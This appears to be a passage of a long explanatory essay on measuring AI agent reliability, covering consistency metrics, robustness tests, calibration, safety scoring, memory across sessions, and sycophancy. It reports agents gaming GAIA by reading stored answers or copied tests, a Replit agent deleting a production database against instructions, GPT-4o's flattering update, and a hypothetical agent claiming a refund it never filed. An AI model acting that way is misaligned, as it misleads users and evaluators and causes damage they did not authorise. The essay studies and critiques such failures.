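The excess can also be explained by the score comparing each run with itself, which always gives agreement. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by averaging the similarity over pairs of different runs, which gives an unbiased estimate. For pass-or-fail results, the same correction turns a score S into (KS − 1)/(K − 1). The shop's agent would get (5 × 0.36 − 1)/4 = 0.2 instead of 0.36. The corrected value can be negative for a single task, but these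 deviations average out over many tasks.

The preprint had a more serious error. Its formula divided the sample variance of the results by p̂(1 − p̂) and subtracted the ratio from 1. For pass-or-fail data from K runs, that ratio is always K/(K − 1) unless every run has the same result, so with five runs it was 1.25. The score was then negative and the software replaced it with 0, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five got the same score as one that succeeded three times.

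Four readers independently noticed the problem, and the final paper uses the corrected formula. The essay on the preprint gives a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency. Under the original formula, those figures are the share of tasks on which all five runs ended the same way. They are still useful, but they aren't comparable with the newer scores.

### What Rabanser and colleagues tested

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and people answer more than 90% of them correctly. They used the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that remained after the audit. Every agent ran each task five times, at temperature zero if the model allowed it. They used one harness per benchmark, so a different harness might give a different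 profile.

For the final version, the team also had to stop agents from finding the answers to GAIA. The harness had stored each correct answer in a directory the agent could open, and some agents had gone to websites with copies of the test. An agent that copies the answer looks accurate and consistent.

To measure robustness, the researchers changed one condition at a time and divided the agent's new accuracy by its usual accuracy, capping the score at 1. If accuracy falls from 80% to 68%, the score is 0.85. To test rewording, they had GPT-4o write five versions of each request in the style of a hurried person, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In τ-bench, the simulated customer kept a matching style for the rest of the conversation. To test format changes, they used software to rename data fields and rewrite times, so that "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM". To test faults, they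 used it to make tool calls fail with timeouts, server errors and similar problems.

To measure predictability, the researchers asked the agent after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it had got the task right. Calibration measures how closely the agent's confidence matches its success rate. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score combines the two, and is 1 minus the average squared gap between the confidence, as a fraction of 100, and the result, counted as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

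An agent can be well calibrated and still be useless at discrimination. If it succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence, its calibration is perfect, but its discrimination is 0.5, which is no better than chance. A shop that wants to send doubtful refunds to a human couldn't use the agent's confidence to choose which ones to send.

### What they found

The 15 agents had outcome consistency scores between 0.55 and 0.87, or about 0.44 to 0.84 after the correction for five runs. The corrected scores mean that two runs of the same task ended differently about 8% of the time for the most consistent agent and 28% for the least. The researchers had removed sampling as a cause of variation where they could, so outcomes may differ more often for users at normal settings.

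All 15 agents scored higher for consistency in which actions they took than in the order they took them. Rabanser and colleagues call this a "what but not when" pattern and attribute it to unstable planning. However, under the formula in the paper, the score for actions can never be lower than the score for order, because any difference in the mix of actions also requires edits to the sequence. Only the size of the gap, 0.09 to 0.19, would then be a finding. If the team took the square root, as *Methodology* describes, the score for actions could be lower. Runs 1 and 3 of the shop's agent, for example, would differ by 0.39 on actions and only 0.25 on order. Even then, a gap need not mean that the agent plans badly, because the order of two steps often doesn't matter.

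Rewording requests hurt the agents' performance more than technical faults did. Eight of the 15 agents scored 1.00 when tools failed, but scores with reworded requests ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. The drop was larger on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has only a few valid actions, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead to an entirely different web search.

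The faults were quite mild, so this result doesn't show that agents generally handle faults better than rewording. The software started a fault in 20% of tool calls, but in the published pseudocode it retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) returned an error to the agent. An agent that made 20 calls per run would see an error in about a third of its runs.

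Raj and colleagues report nearly the opposite result about changes to an agent's surroundings. In their tests on coding, data and function-calling tasks, agents that coped well with rewording were brittle when the structure of the task changed. Their changes were more drastic than new date formats. For one coding task, they removed the problem description, and the agent had to fetch it from a simulated issue tracker. Any ranking of the changes agents handle best depends heavily on how hard each test is, and neither team had a common scale for difficulty. A company would learn more by testing the changes it expects, such as its next database update.

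Calibration has improved considerably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and it ranged from 0.54 to 0.75 across both benchmarks. On τ-bench, most models' stated confidence was no better than chance at picking out the tasks to hand over, though Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Twenty-six tasks are too few to rank the models on this, but they are enough to suggest that a shop should check an agent's stated confidence before relying on it.

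### How the parts add up, and why safety stays out

The total reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability. The highest total was 0.87, from an agent with 74.6% accuracy. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, had a total of 0.85.

An open review of the preprint on PREreview objects that equal weights don't match any particular user's priorities. A bank would care much more about whether an agent breaks rules than about whether its costs vary, but the owner of an AI research assistant might not. The reviewer also suspects that some of the twelve scores overlap and count the same property twice. Using only the Brier score for predictability avoids part of this problem, since it already reflects both calibration and discrimination.

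The Brier score also makes the total depend on accuracy again. If an agent reports its average success rate p as its confidence in every answer, its Brier score is 1 − p(1 − p). This is 0.75 for an agent that succeeds half the time and 0.99 for one that succeeds 99% of the time, although neither agent's confidence distinguishes its good answers from its bad ones. The separate scores are therefore more informative than the total.

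Rabanser and colleagues accept that their choice of measures is partly subjective. They chose them before running the experiments so that the results could not influence the choice, and they invite users to change the weights or drop parts that don't apply.

The total leaves out safety because an average can hide rare disasters. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database although its instructions forbade such changes. If safety were one of four equal parts, an agent like that could make up for the failure by being easy to predict or handling typos well. All 15 agents also scored higher on safety than on the total, so including safety would have raised every total.

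Safety has two scores, compliance and harm severity. The judge model, GPT-4o, checks the record of each run against a list of rules, such as verifying the customer's identity and charging the right amount. Compliance is the share of tasks with no violation. Harm severity depends on how bad the violations were, with a weight of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The combined score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and their average weight.

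Keeping safety separate only partly solves the problem, because the safety score is also an average. An agent that deletes a database in one task out of 100 and breaks no other rule gets 0.99. A company would need to see the number of severe violations, which Rabanser and colleagues chart for τ-bench. Severe violations were rare, and the newest models broke fewer rules than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all models. These counts depend on GPT-4o's judgment, and the PREreview reviewer points out that nobody has established how reliable that judgment is. Rabanser and colleagues are still revising how they measure safety.

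### Does an agent have to take the same path each time?

Rabanser and colleagues include the agent's path, which pass^k doesn't measure and many users wouldn't care about, because two correct runs can carry different risks. For example, an agent might sometimes check the stock before charging the customer's card and sometimes charge first. Both orders normally end in a completed sale, but if the system crashes between the two steps, only charging first can leave the customer paying for something the shop doesn't have. Varying paths also make it harder for an auditor to confirm that the agent followed the rules, or for a programmer to undo its changes.

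Consistency would also matter if agents that keep changing their path fail more often. Yagubyan (2026) tested this in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* with 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact's address and sending an email. Six models ran each task ten times at temperature 1.0, producing 1,140 traces, or records of a run. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the mini versions of both, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, all well behind today's best. The tools were simulated and always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the model.

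Yagubyan measured the similarity of tool sequences by edit distance, much as Rabanser and colleagues do. He also measured how closely the arguments matched. Arguments are the details the agent passes to each tool, such as a search phrase or a date. Average similarity was 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments. Fewer than 5% of the final messages to the user were exact matches.

Agents were correct in 90.2% of runs for combinations of a model and a task where the similarity of tool sequences was at least 0.90, and in 61.2% for combinations where it was lower. Differences in tool arguments had no statistically significant relation to success (correlation 0.12). Yagubyan concludes that developers can use the similarity of tool sequences as a sign of reliability even without an answer key.

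The gap of 29 percentage points doesn't show that varying the path causes failures. Some tasks are harder or vaguer, which could lead an agent both to try different tools and to get the answer wrong. Vague requests like "What should I focus on this week?" had a sequence similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.89 for clearly specified tasks. Weaker models could produce the same pattern, and Llama had by far the lowest similarity, at 0.71. A better test would compare runs of the same model on the same task to see whether those that left the usual path failed more often. An even stronger test would make the agent follow a fixed path in a randomly chosen half of the runs.

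Yagubyan's grading of the runs also contributes to the result. A run counted as correct only if it used every tool on the task's list. One task is to find the total value of the electronics in stock, and its list includes a calculator. An agent that added up the prices correctly without the calculator would fail. If it used the calculator in only half of its runs, its sequences would become less similar and its success rate would drop, even if every total was right.

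The evidence that arguments don't matter is even weaker. With 114 combinations of model and task, a correlation of 0.12 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.07 to 0.30. The correlation between tool sequences and success was 0.32, so the data don't rule out a correlation for arguments that is nearly as large. The measure also treats a harmless difference, such as searching for "alice" instead of "Alice", the same as a harmful one, such as refunding $540 instead of $54. Wrong amounts were the most common violation that Rabanser and colleagues found. A developer can ignore variation in search phrases but should still check every amount and recipient.

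Yagubyan suggests comparing an agent's first two tool calls with a reference run, because 60% of the divergences began there. But the agents made only about two to three calls per task, so those two calls were most of the run. For longer tasks, Raj and colleagues instead give more weight to differences near the end. They argue that an agent may reasonably start in different places while it gathers information, but that if its runs still differ at the end, it probably lacks a sound understanding of the task. Their weighting seems more plausible for a coding agent, which might read the files in any order before it makes a change. It would be a poor rule for a refund, where the identity check has to come early.

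Many tasks also have several good paths. A programmer can add a check to a login form by starting with the page, the server or the tests, and an agent that knows all three ways may cope better when one is blocked. Variety also matters in brainstorming, where a tool that gives the same ideas every time is not much use. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving trajectory consistency out of the score where variety is valuable. In their essay, they also raise the idea of agents that explore different strategies during development and then follow a fixed plan once deployed.

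Similarity isn't quite the right measure for auditing. In the invented example, run 3 never read the return policy, yet the score for actions was still 0.92. If the agent had skipped the policy in every run, the score could have been a perfect 1. An auditor would do better to list the few required steps and any order that matters, such as checking identity before issuing a refund, and test every run against that list. The compliance score already works this way. The agent can then vary how it does the rest of the task.

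## Third view: a reliable agent keeps being helpful to its users

On the third view, an agent is reliable if its users can keep counting on it for help that is worth the effort of asking, even as their tasks change. For example, a teacher who plans her lessons with an agent brings it a new task every week, and she keeps coming back as long as the help is worth that effort. Pass^k and the reliability profile both come from rerunning fixed tasks, which is seldom how people use an agent.

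If the teacher asks for short answers in January, she shouldn't have to ask again in February. An agent that kept sending her long answers might score well on trajectory consistency, but she would have to correct it every week. A good agent should therefore change its behavior as it learns what she wants, while staying consistently helpful to her.

Kaur, Dammu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, make a similar argument about search and shopping agents. They propose measuring how an agent's behavior improves from one session to the next, because most evaluations use fixed queries and a fixed picture of the user, while real users' goals shift. Their simulated shopping trials also showed that learning can go wrong when agents carry feedback from an earlier session into a later one where it no longer fits. Someone who bought the cheapest headphones for the gym, for instance,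 may not want the cheapest ones as a wedding present.

### Six measures and how they can mislead

Each of the measures below can improve for a reason that has nothing to do with better help.

| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction rating | How the user feels about a session, often from 1 to 5 | She may be happy with a wrong answer |
| Goal completion | Whether she got what she came for | It leaves out how much work she had to do |
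| Repeated corrections | How often she has to restate a preference | The number also falls if she stops bothering |
| Conversation length | How many messages a session takes | A session can be short because she gave up |
| Adherence to known preferences | How often replies follow what she has asked for before | An old preference may not suit the new task |
| Return rate | The share of users who come back within a set period | It doesn't reveal why they came back or stayed away |

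Goal completion is often the hardest of these to measure outside a test, because the company has to find out what the user wanted and whether she got it. It can check a database to see whether she got a refund, but there is no such record of whether career advice helped her. Corrections are easier to count, but they depend on the user's patience as well as the agent's memory. If an agent forgets three times that a user wants bullet points, its adherence drops each time, but the number of corrections rises only when she complains.

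### MultiSessionCollab

*MULTISESSIONCOLLAB* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents become more helpful as they learn a user's preferences. It used 100 simulated users, all played by Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Each user has a persona and three preferences drawn at random from a list of 20. One might want replies of at most three sentences, a confidence estimate with every answer and no pleasantries. Another might want the agent to explain one small step at a time and wait for confirmation.

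In each session, the user brings one problem in mathematics, logic, general knowledge or medicine. Only she can see its full text, and she describes it vaguely at first, so the agent has to ask questions. She also keeps a draft answer that the agent never sees, which starts as "I don't know". She updates the draft when a reply is useful and follows all three preferences. If a reply breaks a preference, she leaves the draft unchanged and tells the agent what to fix. The session ends when she is satisfied, when she decides the agent can't help further, or after ten turns.

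The user then starts a new session with a different problem and the same three preferences. Each user has 20 sessions on each of five problem sets, so every agent takes part in 10,000 sessions. Mehri and colleagues measure task success (whether the final draft is correct), user effort (how many times the user had to enforce a preference) and conversation length.

An agent without memory starts every session knowing nothing about the user. In the researchers' memory system, the agent writes notes after each session on what the user asked it to change and how to satisfy her. The notes become part of its instructions for the next session, and before each reply a model picks out those relevant to that point in the conversation. After 20 sessions, the notes averaged 216 tokens, about a hundredth of the length of the full conversations.

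The table gives the results with Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, averaged over the five problem sets.

| Condition | Correct final drafts | Corrections per session | Messages per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| User has no preferences | 62.3% | none | 12.4 |
| User has preferences, agent has no memory | 41.8% | 2.98 | 16.0 |
| User has preferences, agent has memory | 46.4% | 1.96 | 14.5 |
| Researchers tell the agent the preferences | 46.3% | 1.61 | 14.2 |

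With memory, users made about a third fewer corrections. Memory also raised task success by 4.6 percentage points, but following the preferences had lowered it by more than 20 points, so memory recovered less than a quarter of the loss. An agent that knew the preferences from the start had no higher task success. Most of the loss must therefore have come from the difficulty of solving problems while following the preferences, as might happen with a hard mathematics problem and a three-sentence limit.

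Some of the gain in success also comes from the test's design. A simulated user learns nothing from a reply that breaks a preference, but a real person who wanted three sentences and got four could still read them. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge this and chose the rule to isolate the effect of following preferences. The drop in corrections probably better indicates how memory would help real users.

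Memory did not help every agent. Qwen-2.5-7B, a much smaller model, needed almost as many corrections with memory as without (2.62 against 2.67), and its success rate fell by a point. The researchers then trained it to write better notes, using a judge model that rewarded notes for covering all the user's complaints. After training, it needed 2.01 corrections, and its success rate was 3.4 points higher than without memory. With gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, memory helped overall but increased corrections on medical questions from 3.26 to 3.76.

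In another comparison, the agent received its last three conversations with the user instead of notes. On the logic problems, this reduced corrections to 1.68 per session, compared with 1.89 with notes and 2.96 with no memory. But only 26.4% of the final drafts were correct, about the same as with no memory and well below the 30.3% with notes. The paper states that notes gave better results on every measure, but its correction counts for these problems contradict that. The results also support reporting effort and success separately, since users who made fewer corrections than those with no memory didn't get more correct answers.

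Memory saved effort by reducing corrections and shortening conversations. These savings grew fastest over the first five sessions and leveled off over the last ten. Memory's advantage in task success rose less steadily and was close to zero in some sessions.

Mehri and colleagues also ran a study with 19 volunteers from their university, who had backgrounds in computer science and electrical engineering. Each volunteer worked through three-session series with and without agent memory, and held the agent to preferences the researchers assigned. By the third coding session, the median conversation took 6 turns with memory and 10 without. Average satisfaction in that session was 3.9 out of 5 with memory and 2.6 without.

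In the first coding session, the agent without memory received the higher rating, 3.8 against 3.4. Neither agent had anything to remember yet, so this difference was presumably chance. Satisfaction with the agent without memory then fell as people had to repeat themselves. A company that asked for ratings only after the first session would have chosen the worse agent.

The volunteers' ratings may exaggerate the benefit, because the researchers revealed what they were interested in by asking after every session how well the agent had remembered the volunteers' preferences. All twelve sessions took place within about an hour and a half, so the study doesn't show whether anyone would have come back the following week. Some volunteers noticed that the agent followed a preference better when they restated it than when it relied on its notes.

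### Learning preferences from weak signals

Notes of 216 tokens are enough for three preferences, but a real user may have dozens. Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, gave simulated users an average of 43 each and built a system called VARS to choose which ones the agent should see before each reply. VARS stores every preference as a card with a condition and an action, such as "solving algebra" and "show each step". It then ranks the cards by this score:

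score = relevance to the request + z · v

Here v is a list of 256 numbers that represents the card, and z is a list of the same length that represents the user. The product z · v is large when the card resembles cards that have worked well for this user before. The list z is a weighted sum of a long-term part, which carries over between sessions, and a short-term part, which starts from zero in each session.

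VARS learns z from the user's next message. Words like "incorrect" or "redo" give a reward r of −1, and words like "thanks" or "continue" give up to +1. The system then changes both parts of z in proportion to

g × (r − b) × (average v of the cards it used − average v it expected to use)

where b is the user's usual reward and g, between 0 and 1, is a guess at how far the choice of cards was responsible. If the user complains although VARS had found a relevant card, g is only 0.2, because the fault probably lay in how the model used the card. A better reaction than usual moves z toward the cards in use, and a worse one moves it away. The signal is weak because a single word is poor evidence of what the user liked or disliked, but it doesn't require her to rate anything.

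Hao and colleagues tested six systems on mathematics and coding, with 60 users and 60 sessions per user. The agent was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. A timeout is a session that used up all ten turns without completing the task.

| System | Tasks completed | Timeouts | User's text per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| VARS | 55.2% | 26.4% | 194 tokens |
| Notes after each session | 54.4% | 28.8% | 208 tokens |
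| No memory | 54.3% | 29.2% | 233 tokens |
| Preference cards without z | 52.0% | 44.3% | 188 tokens |

Measured by completed tasks alone, memory made little difference. In MultiSessionCollab, too, memory had raised this small model's success rate by only 1.5 points. The difference in completed tasks between VARS and the notes was well within what chance could produce. VARS did reduce timeouts and the amount the user had to type, but the p-values (0.046 and 0.021, respectively) come from one-sided tests, which test only for an improvement. In a two-sided test they would double, and only the difference in typing would stay below the usual limit of 0.05.

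The benefit also depends on how one defines effort. Hao and colleagues count the user's tokens, whereas Mehri and colleagues count corrections. VARS had slightly more corrections per turn than the notes (0.186 against 0.175), although this difference could be chance too. A low token count can also mean that the user has lost interest. Users typed least with the preference cards alone, the system with by far the most timeouts, and Hao and colleagues list users who disengage early among its typical failures.

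### What a return visit shows

A return rate can be measured without a survey, and it reflects what people do rather than what they report. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI argues for using it. The company says it cares less about time spent than about whether users got what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is "useful enough to come back to".

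*Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) reports how many users returned to AVA, an agent that answers policy researchers' questions from a library of World Bank reports. AVA cites the page for each claim and declines to answer if the reports don't support an answer. Between May and August 2025, 26.6% of its users had more than one session, which Karnatak and colleagues consider comparable to or better than the norm for productivity apps.

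It is hard to tell from that figure how helpful AVA was. Until 9 July its library held only about 50 reports, and AVA declined 40% to 70% of questions. The team then expanded the library to more than 4,000 reports, and AVA declined fewer than 10%. People who tried AVA in May therefore used a very different product from those who tried it in August. Those who joined in late August also had only a few days to return.

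A user may also leave because one good answer was enough, or return because the first answer was poor. Users can react to the same refusal in opposite ways. One interviewee called "I don't know" half of the answer he was looking for, while another said they would turn to Google after repeated refusals.

The surveys were much more favorable. At the end of the study, 89% of 118 users said they would recommend AVA to others in their field. But the study also randomly gave 80% of registrants immediate access and made the rest wait. When Karnatak and colleagues asked both groups how much time AI tools had saved them, they found no significant difference, and the people without access gave slightly higher estimates.

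AVA may still have been useful. In the group without access to AVA, 80% had used another AI service in the past week, compared with 24% of AVA's users. The comparison was therefore largely between AVA and tools like ChatGPT, and AVA may have saved about as much time as the tools it replaced. The sample was also small, since only 364 of the 2,764 registrants completed the final survey.

The paper's abstract instead associates sustained use with 2.4 to 3.9 hours saved per week. This figure compares people who returned with people who didn't, and those who find a tool useful are more likely to return. It also appears to include a lead of about 0.6 hours that returning users already had at the start. The regression gives these users an extra gain of 1.8 to 3.3 hours, which is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and adding the 0.6 hours gives 2.4 to 3.9.

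People can also keep returning to something that does them no good. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, twice about a year apart. It found that sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. Of the 439 people who answered both surveys, 331 still used chatbots at the end, which a product team would consider excellent retention. The finding does not establish that AI companionship causes lower well-being, and a companion is a different product from an agent that handles refunds. But a company that tracked only return visits could not detect whether its users were worse off.

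### Ratings can reward flattery

Many people enjoy hearing that they are right, so a company that selects or trains a model by its users' ratings may end up with one that flatters them and supports their bad ideas. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. A sycophantic model could be consistent and popular and still serve its users badly.

This happened to OpenAI in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how. In the last stage of training, the model writes responses to prompts, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but by OpenAI's early assessment,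 together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks before launch didn't reveal the problem. The model did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could confirm their impression. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the users' approval and decided to launch.

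The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model was validating users' doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It later said the launch was "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when users' ratings look good.

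OpenAI gives no figures for how much more sycophantic the model became, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs signal from the effects of the other changes. Its account is therefore stronger evidence about testing than about training. Favorable ratings from real users didn't reveal the problem, and the company went ahead partly because of them.

VARS also learns from approval, but it can only use a "thanks" to choose among preferences it has extracted from the user's own messages. Training the whole model on approval can change any part of its behavior, including how readily it agrees. For an agent, it could also change how it reports its own work. Mei may well give the agent a 5 the afternoon it tells her that her refund is on its way, even if it has filed nothing.

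### Memory can make an agent more agreeable

An agent with memory can agree with what a user said earlier as well as what they say now. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes cases in which an agent stores a user's belief, preference or decision and later relies on it in a task that calls for evidence. For example, a note that Mei likes short answers should affect every reply, but her belief that her water bottle has a lifetime warranty should not affect what the agent tells her about the warranty.

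*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people to compare models' responses to requests for personal advice with and without information about the user. Models tended to agree with users more when they had this information, although the effect depended on the model and the type of information. For Llama 4 Scout, past conversations were associated with a 25% increase in this kind of sycophancy, while a short user profile made no significant difference.

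*Recalling Too Well* (2026) suggests the opposite about what form the memory should take. It used generated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception, and checked whether the model then answered a related question incorrectly. Across five models and three memory systems, extracted memories led to more sycophancy than the plain chat history, possibly because a short note can record the user's belief without the discussion around it. But this study measured factual errors, while the earlier one measured agreement about personal matters, so together they don't settle which kind of memory is safer.

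In *PersistBench* (2026), turning memory off substantially reduced sycophancy in all five models compared, but they still failed about 30% of the time. That figure may be too high, because the judge model was given the stored beliefs whether memory was on or off. It may have counted it as a failure when a model agreed with a belief that model had never been given.

These studies compare models with and without a history, but don't follow one user for months to see whether sycophancy grows. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) did track users over time, and found this effect after three weeks of exposure. Whether the effect would level off or get worse over months is an open question.

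Sycophancy could also distort the measures in MultiSessionCollab if real users replaced the simulated ones. An agent that always goes along with its users gets few corrections, has short conversations and follows their known preferences closely. Task success is the only one of the three measures that would show that users were getting wrong answers.

### Checking outcomes and asking again later

A company that takes the third view can measure helpfulness by results instead of relying on how users feel at the end of a session. It can check whether the refund reached the card, whether the code still works a month later, or whether the customer had to write again about the same problem. If it can't check results directly, it can ask users about specific results and compare their answers with those of people who don't have the agent. In the AVA study, the recommendation rate was 89%, but people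 with access reported no significantly greater time savings than people without it, which is a reason to doubt how much the agent helped.

When there is no outcome to check, a company can ask users to rate the advice again once they have had time to act on it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the April update, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI promises to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight, but doesn't explain how it would measure it.

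Later ratings are incomplete because many people never answer. Only 11% of those with access to AVA completed the final survey, and 37% of the Character.AI users took part in the second round. Some users also never find out that the advice was bad. For example, a writer whose agent praised a weak novel may blame the publishers who reject it. Later ratings should therefore correct for some flattery but not all of it, and a company should use actual outcomes wherever it can get them.

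### One score for level and steadiness

A company that has collected ratings still has to summarize them. Suppose three agents, D, E and F, each receive ratings from 1 to 5 for ten sessions.

| | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Ten 4s | Eight 5s and two 1s | Ten 2s |
| Mean | 4.0 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Chance that three sessions all get at least 4 | 100% | 51% | 0% |

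E has the highest mean, although one in five of its sessions went about as badly as possible. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0 for both D and F, so it can't distinguish an agent that is always good from one that is always poor. The last row, pass^3 with success defined as a rating of at least 4, reflects both how high the ratings are and how steady they are. For E it is 0.8³, or 51%.

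That calculation treats E's eight good sessions out of ten as its true success rate. The counting method for pass^k instead gives C(8,3)/C(10,3) = 56/120, or 47%. D's 100% is uncertain too, since ten sessions is a small sample.

The threshold matters even more. If only a 5 counts as success, D drops to 0% and E stays at 51%. If a 2 is enough, D and F both get 100%. A company should choose the threshold before it looks at the results, based on how much a bad session would harm its users. Someone who wants ideas for a party can ignore two useless lists out of ten and may reasonably prefer E.

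For an agent that learns, the order of the sessions also matters. If E's two 1s came in the first two sessions, it may have been learning what the user wanted. Ten sessions contain eight sets of three consecutive sessions, and six of these sets (75%) would be good throughout. If the 1s came in sessions 4 and 8, only two of the eight sets (25%) would be. The mean is 4.2 in both cases, but in the second case the user has little reason to think that the bad sessions are over.

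The same score can include outcomes. Suppose the company checks D's sessions a week later and finds that in two of them, both rated 4, the agent had promised a refund that never arrived. If a good session requires both a rating of at least 4 and a correct outcome, D has eight good sessions out of ten and the same 51% as E. The company could have spotted E's two failures from the ratings, but it would have missed D's without checking the refunds.

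## Do more capable agents become consistent on their own?

A company whose agent gives erratic results can wait for a more capable model, or it can measure consistency and train for it directly. Waiting makes sense if an agent is inconsistent only because it hasn't fully learned its tasks, since more capable agents would then fail less often and become consistent. The opposing view is that consistency improves separately from capability, and more slowly, so agents won't become consistent unless developers work on it.

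Part of the dispute is about the word "capable". It can mean average success, which pass@1 measures, and then every failed run counts against an agent's capability. But it can also mean what an agent can do at its best, which pass@k measures, and then an agent can be capable of a task it fails half the time. Agent B, which solves every task with probability 0.7, might be called 70% capable in the first sense and fully capable but unreliable in the second. Even if both sides agreed on a definition, they would still disagree about whether B's later versions will succeed more consistently without special effort.

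### The case for waiting, and a reply

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues consider the argument for waiting for more capable agents to become consistent on their own. A model with 100% accuracy always succeeds, so it is consistent by definition, and complete confidence in its answers is always justified. The same is true of fairness, since a classifier that makes no errors can't make more of them for one group than another.

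They reply that the argument holds only for models with perfect accuracy. Current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve. Two imperfect models with equal accuracy can still differ in consistency, as agents A and B did when only A's failures were confined to a fixed set of tasks.

High accuracy forces an agent to be consistent, but at the levels most agents have reached, results can still vary a lot between runs. If an agent's average success rate is a, then in two runs of the same task, one succeeds and the other fails at most 2a(1 − a) of the time. That maximum is 32% at 80% accuracy, 18% at 90% and about 2% at 99%.

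The reply shows that consistency is worth measuring now, but developers may not have to train for it, because ordinary improvements in accuracy might still make agents consistent.

### Accuracy and consistency on Princeton's tracker

In the latest results on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, have the same overall consistency score, 0.72, although GPT-5.5's accuracy is 71.1% and Claude 3 Haiku's is 16.7%. Gemini 3.5 Flash is the most accurate of the 15 agents, at 80.0%, but its consistency score is only slightly higher, at 0.77.

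An older version of the tracker's page *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives a similar impression. Agents with 83%, 72% and 32% accuracy had consistency scores of 0.82, 0.73 and 0.76, so the least accurate agent scored higher on consistency than the middle one. Those scores appear to predate the correction to the outcome consistency formula, so the newer results are better evidence.

The table below shows seven models on the 26 airline tasks. The scores come from the tracker's *Provider* page for Google and its pages *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The last two columns are calculated from those scores. The paper describes five runs per task, but these scores fit three. For example, GPT-5.5's 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs, three for each of the 26 tasks. With three runs, a task scores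 1 for consistency if all the runs end the same way and 1/9 if they don't, so the average gives the number of tasks with mixed results.

| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks passed in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.79 | 6 | 18 or 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 | 4 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 5 | 18 or 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.66 | 10 | 12 to 15 |
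| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.79 | 6 | 12 or 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.73 | 8 | 10 to 12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 7 | 1 to 3 |

Claude 3 Haiku is consistent mostly because it keeps failing the same tasks. It failed 16 to 18 of the 26 tasks in every run. Of the tasks it solved at least once, it solved at most 30% in every run, compared with 78% or 79% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 is therefore far more reliable for a customer who wants to get the right result again, and in this respect greater capability does seem to make an agent more consistent.

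The more accurate agent wasn't always more consistent, however. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than GPT-5.2 but had mixed results on ten tasks, compared with six for GPT-5.2. The number of tasks it passed every time may have been no higher than GPT-5.2's. With only 26 tasks, the difference between ten and six could be due to chance.

GAIA, a set of 165 research questions, provides a clearer exception, because the more capable model was less consistent on it, at least in this harness. GPT-5.5's accuracy was 62.8%, compared with 52.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet two runs of the same question ended differently about 25% to 30% of the time for GPT-5.5 and 17% to 20% of the time for Gemini. These ranges allow for either three or five runs per question. According to the tracker's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the model's overall consistency was 0.61 on GAIA, well below its 0.84 on the airline tasks.

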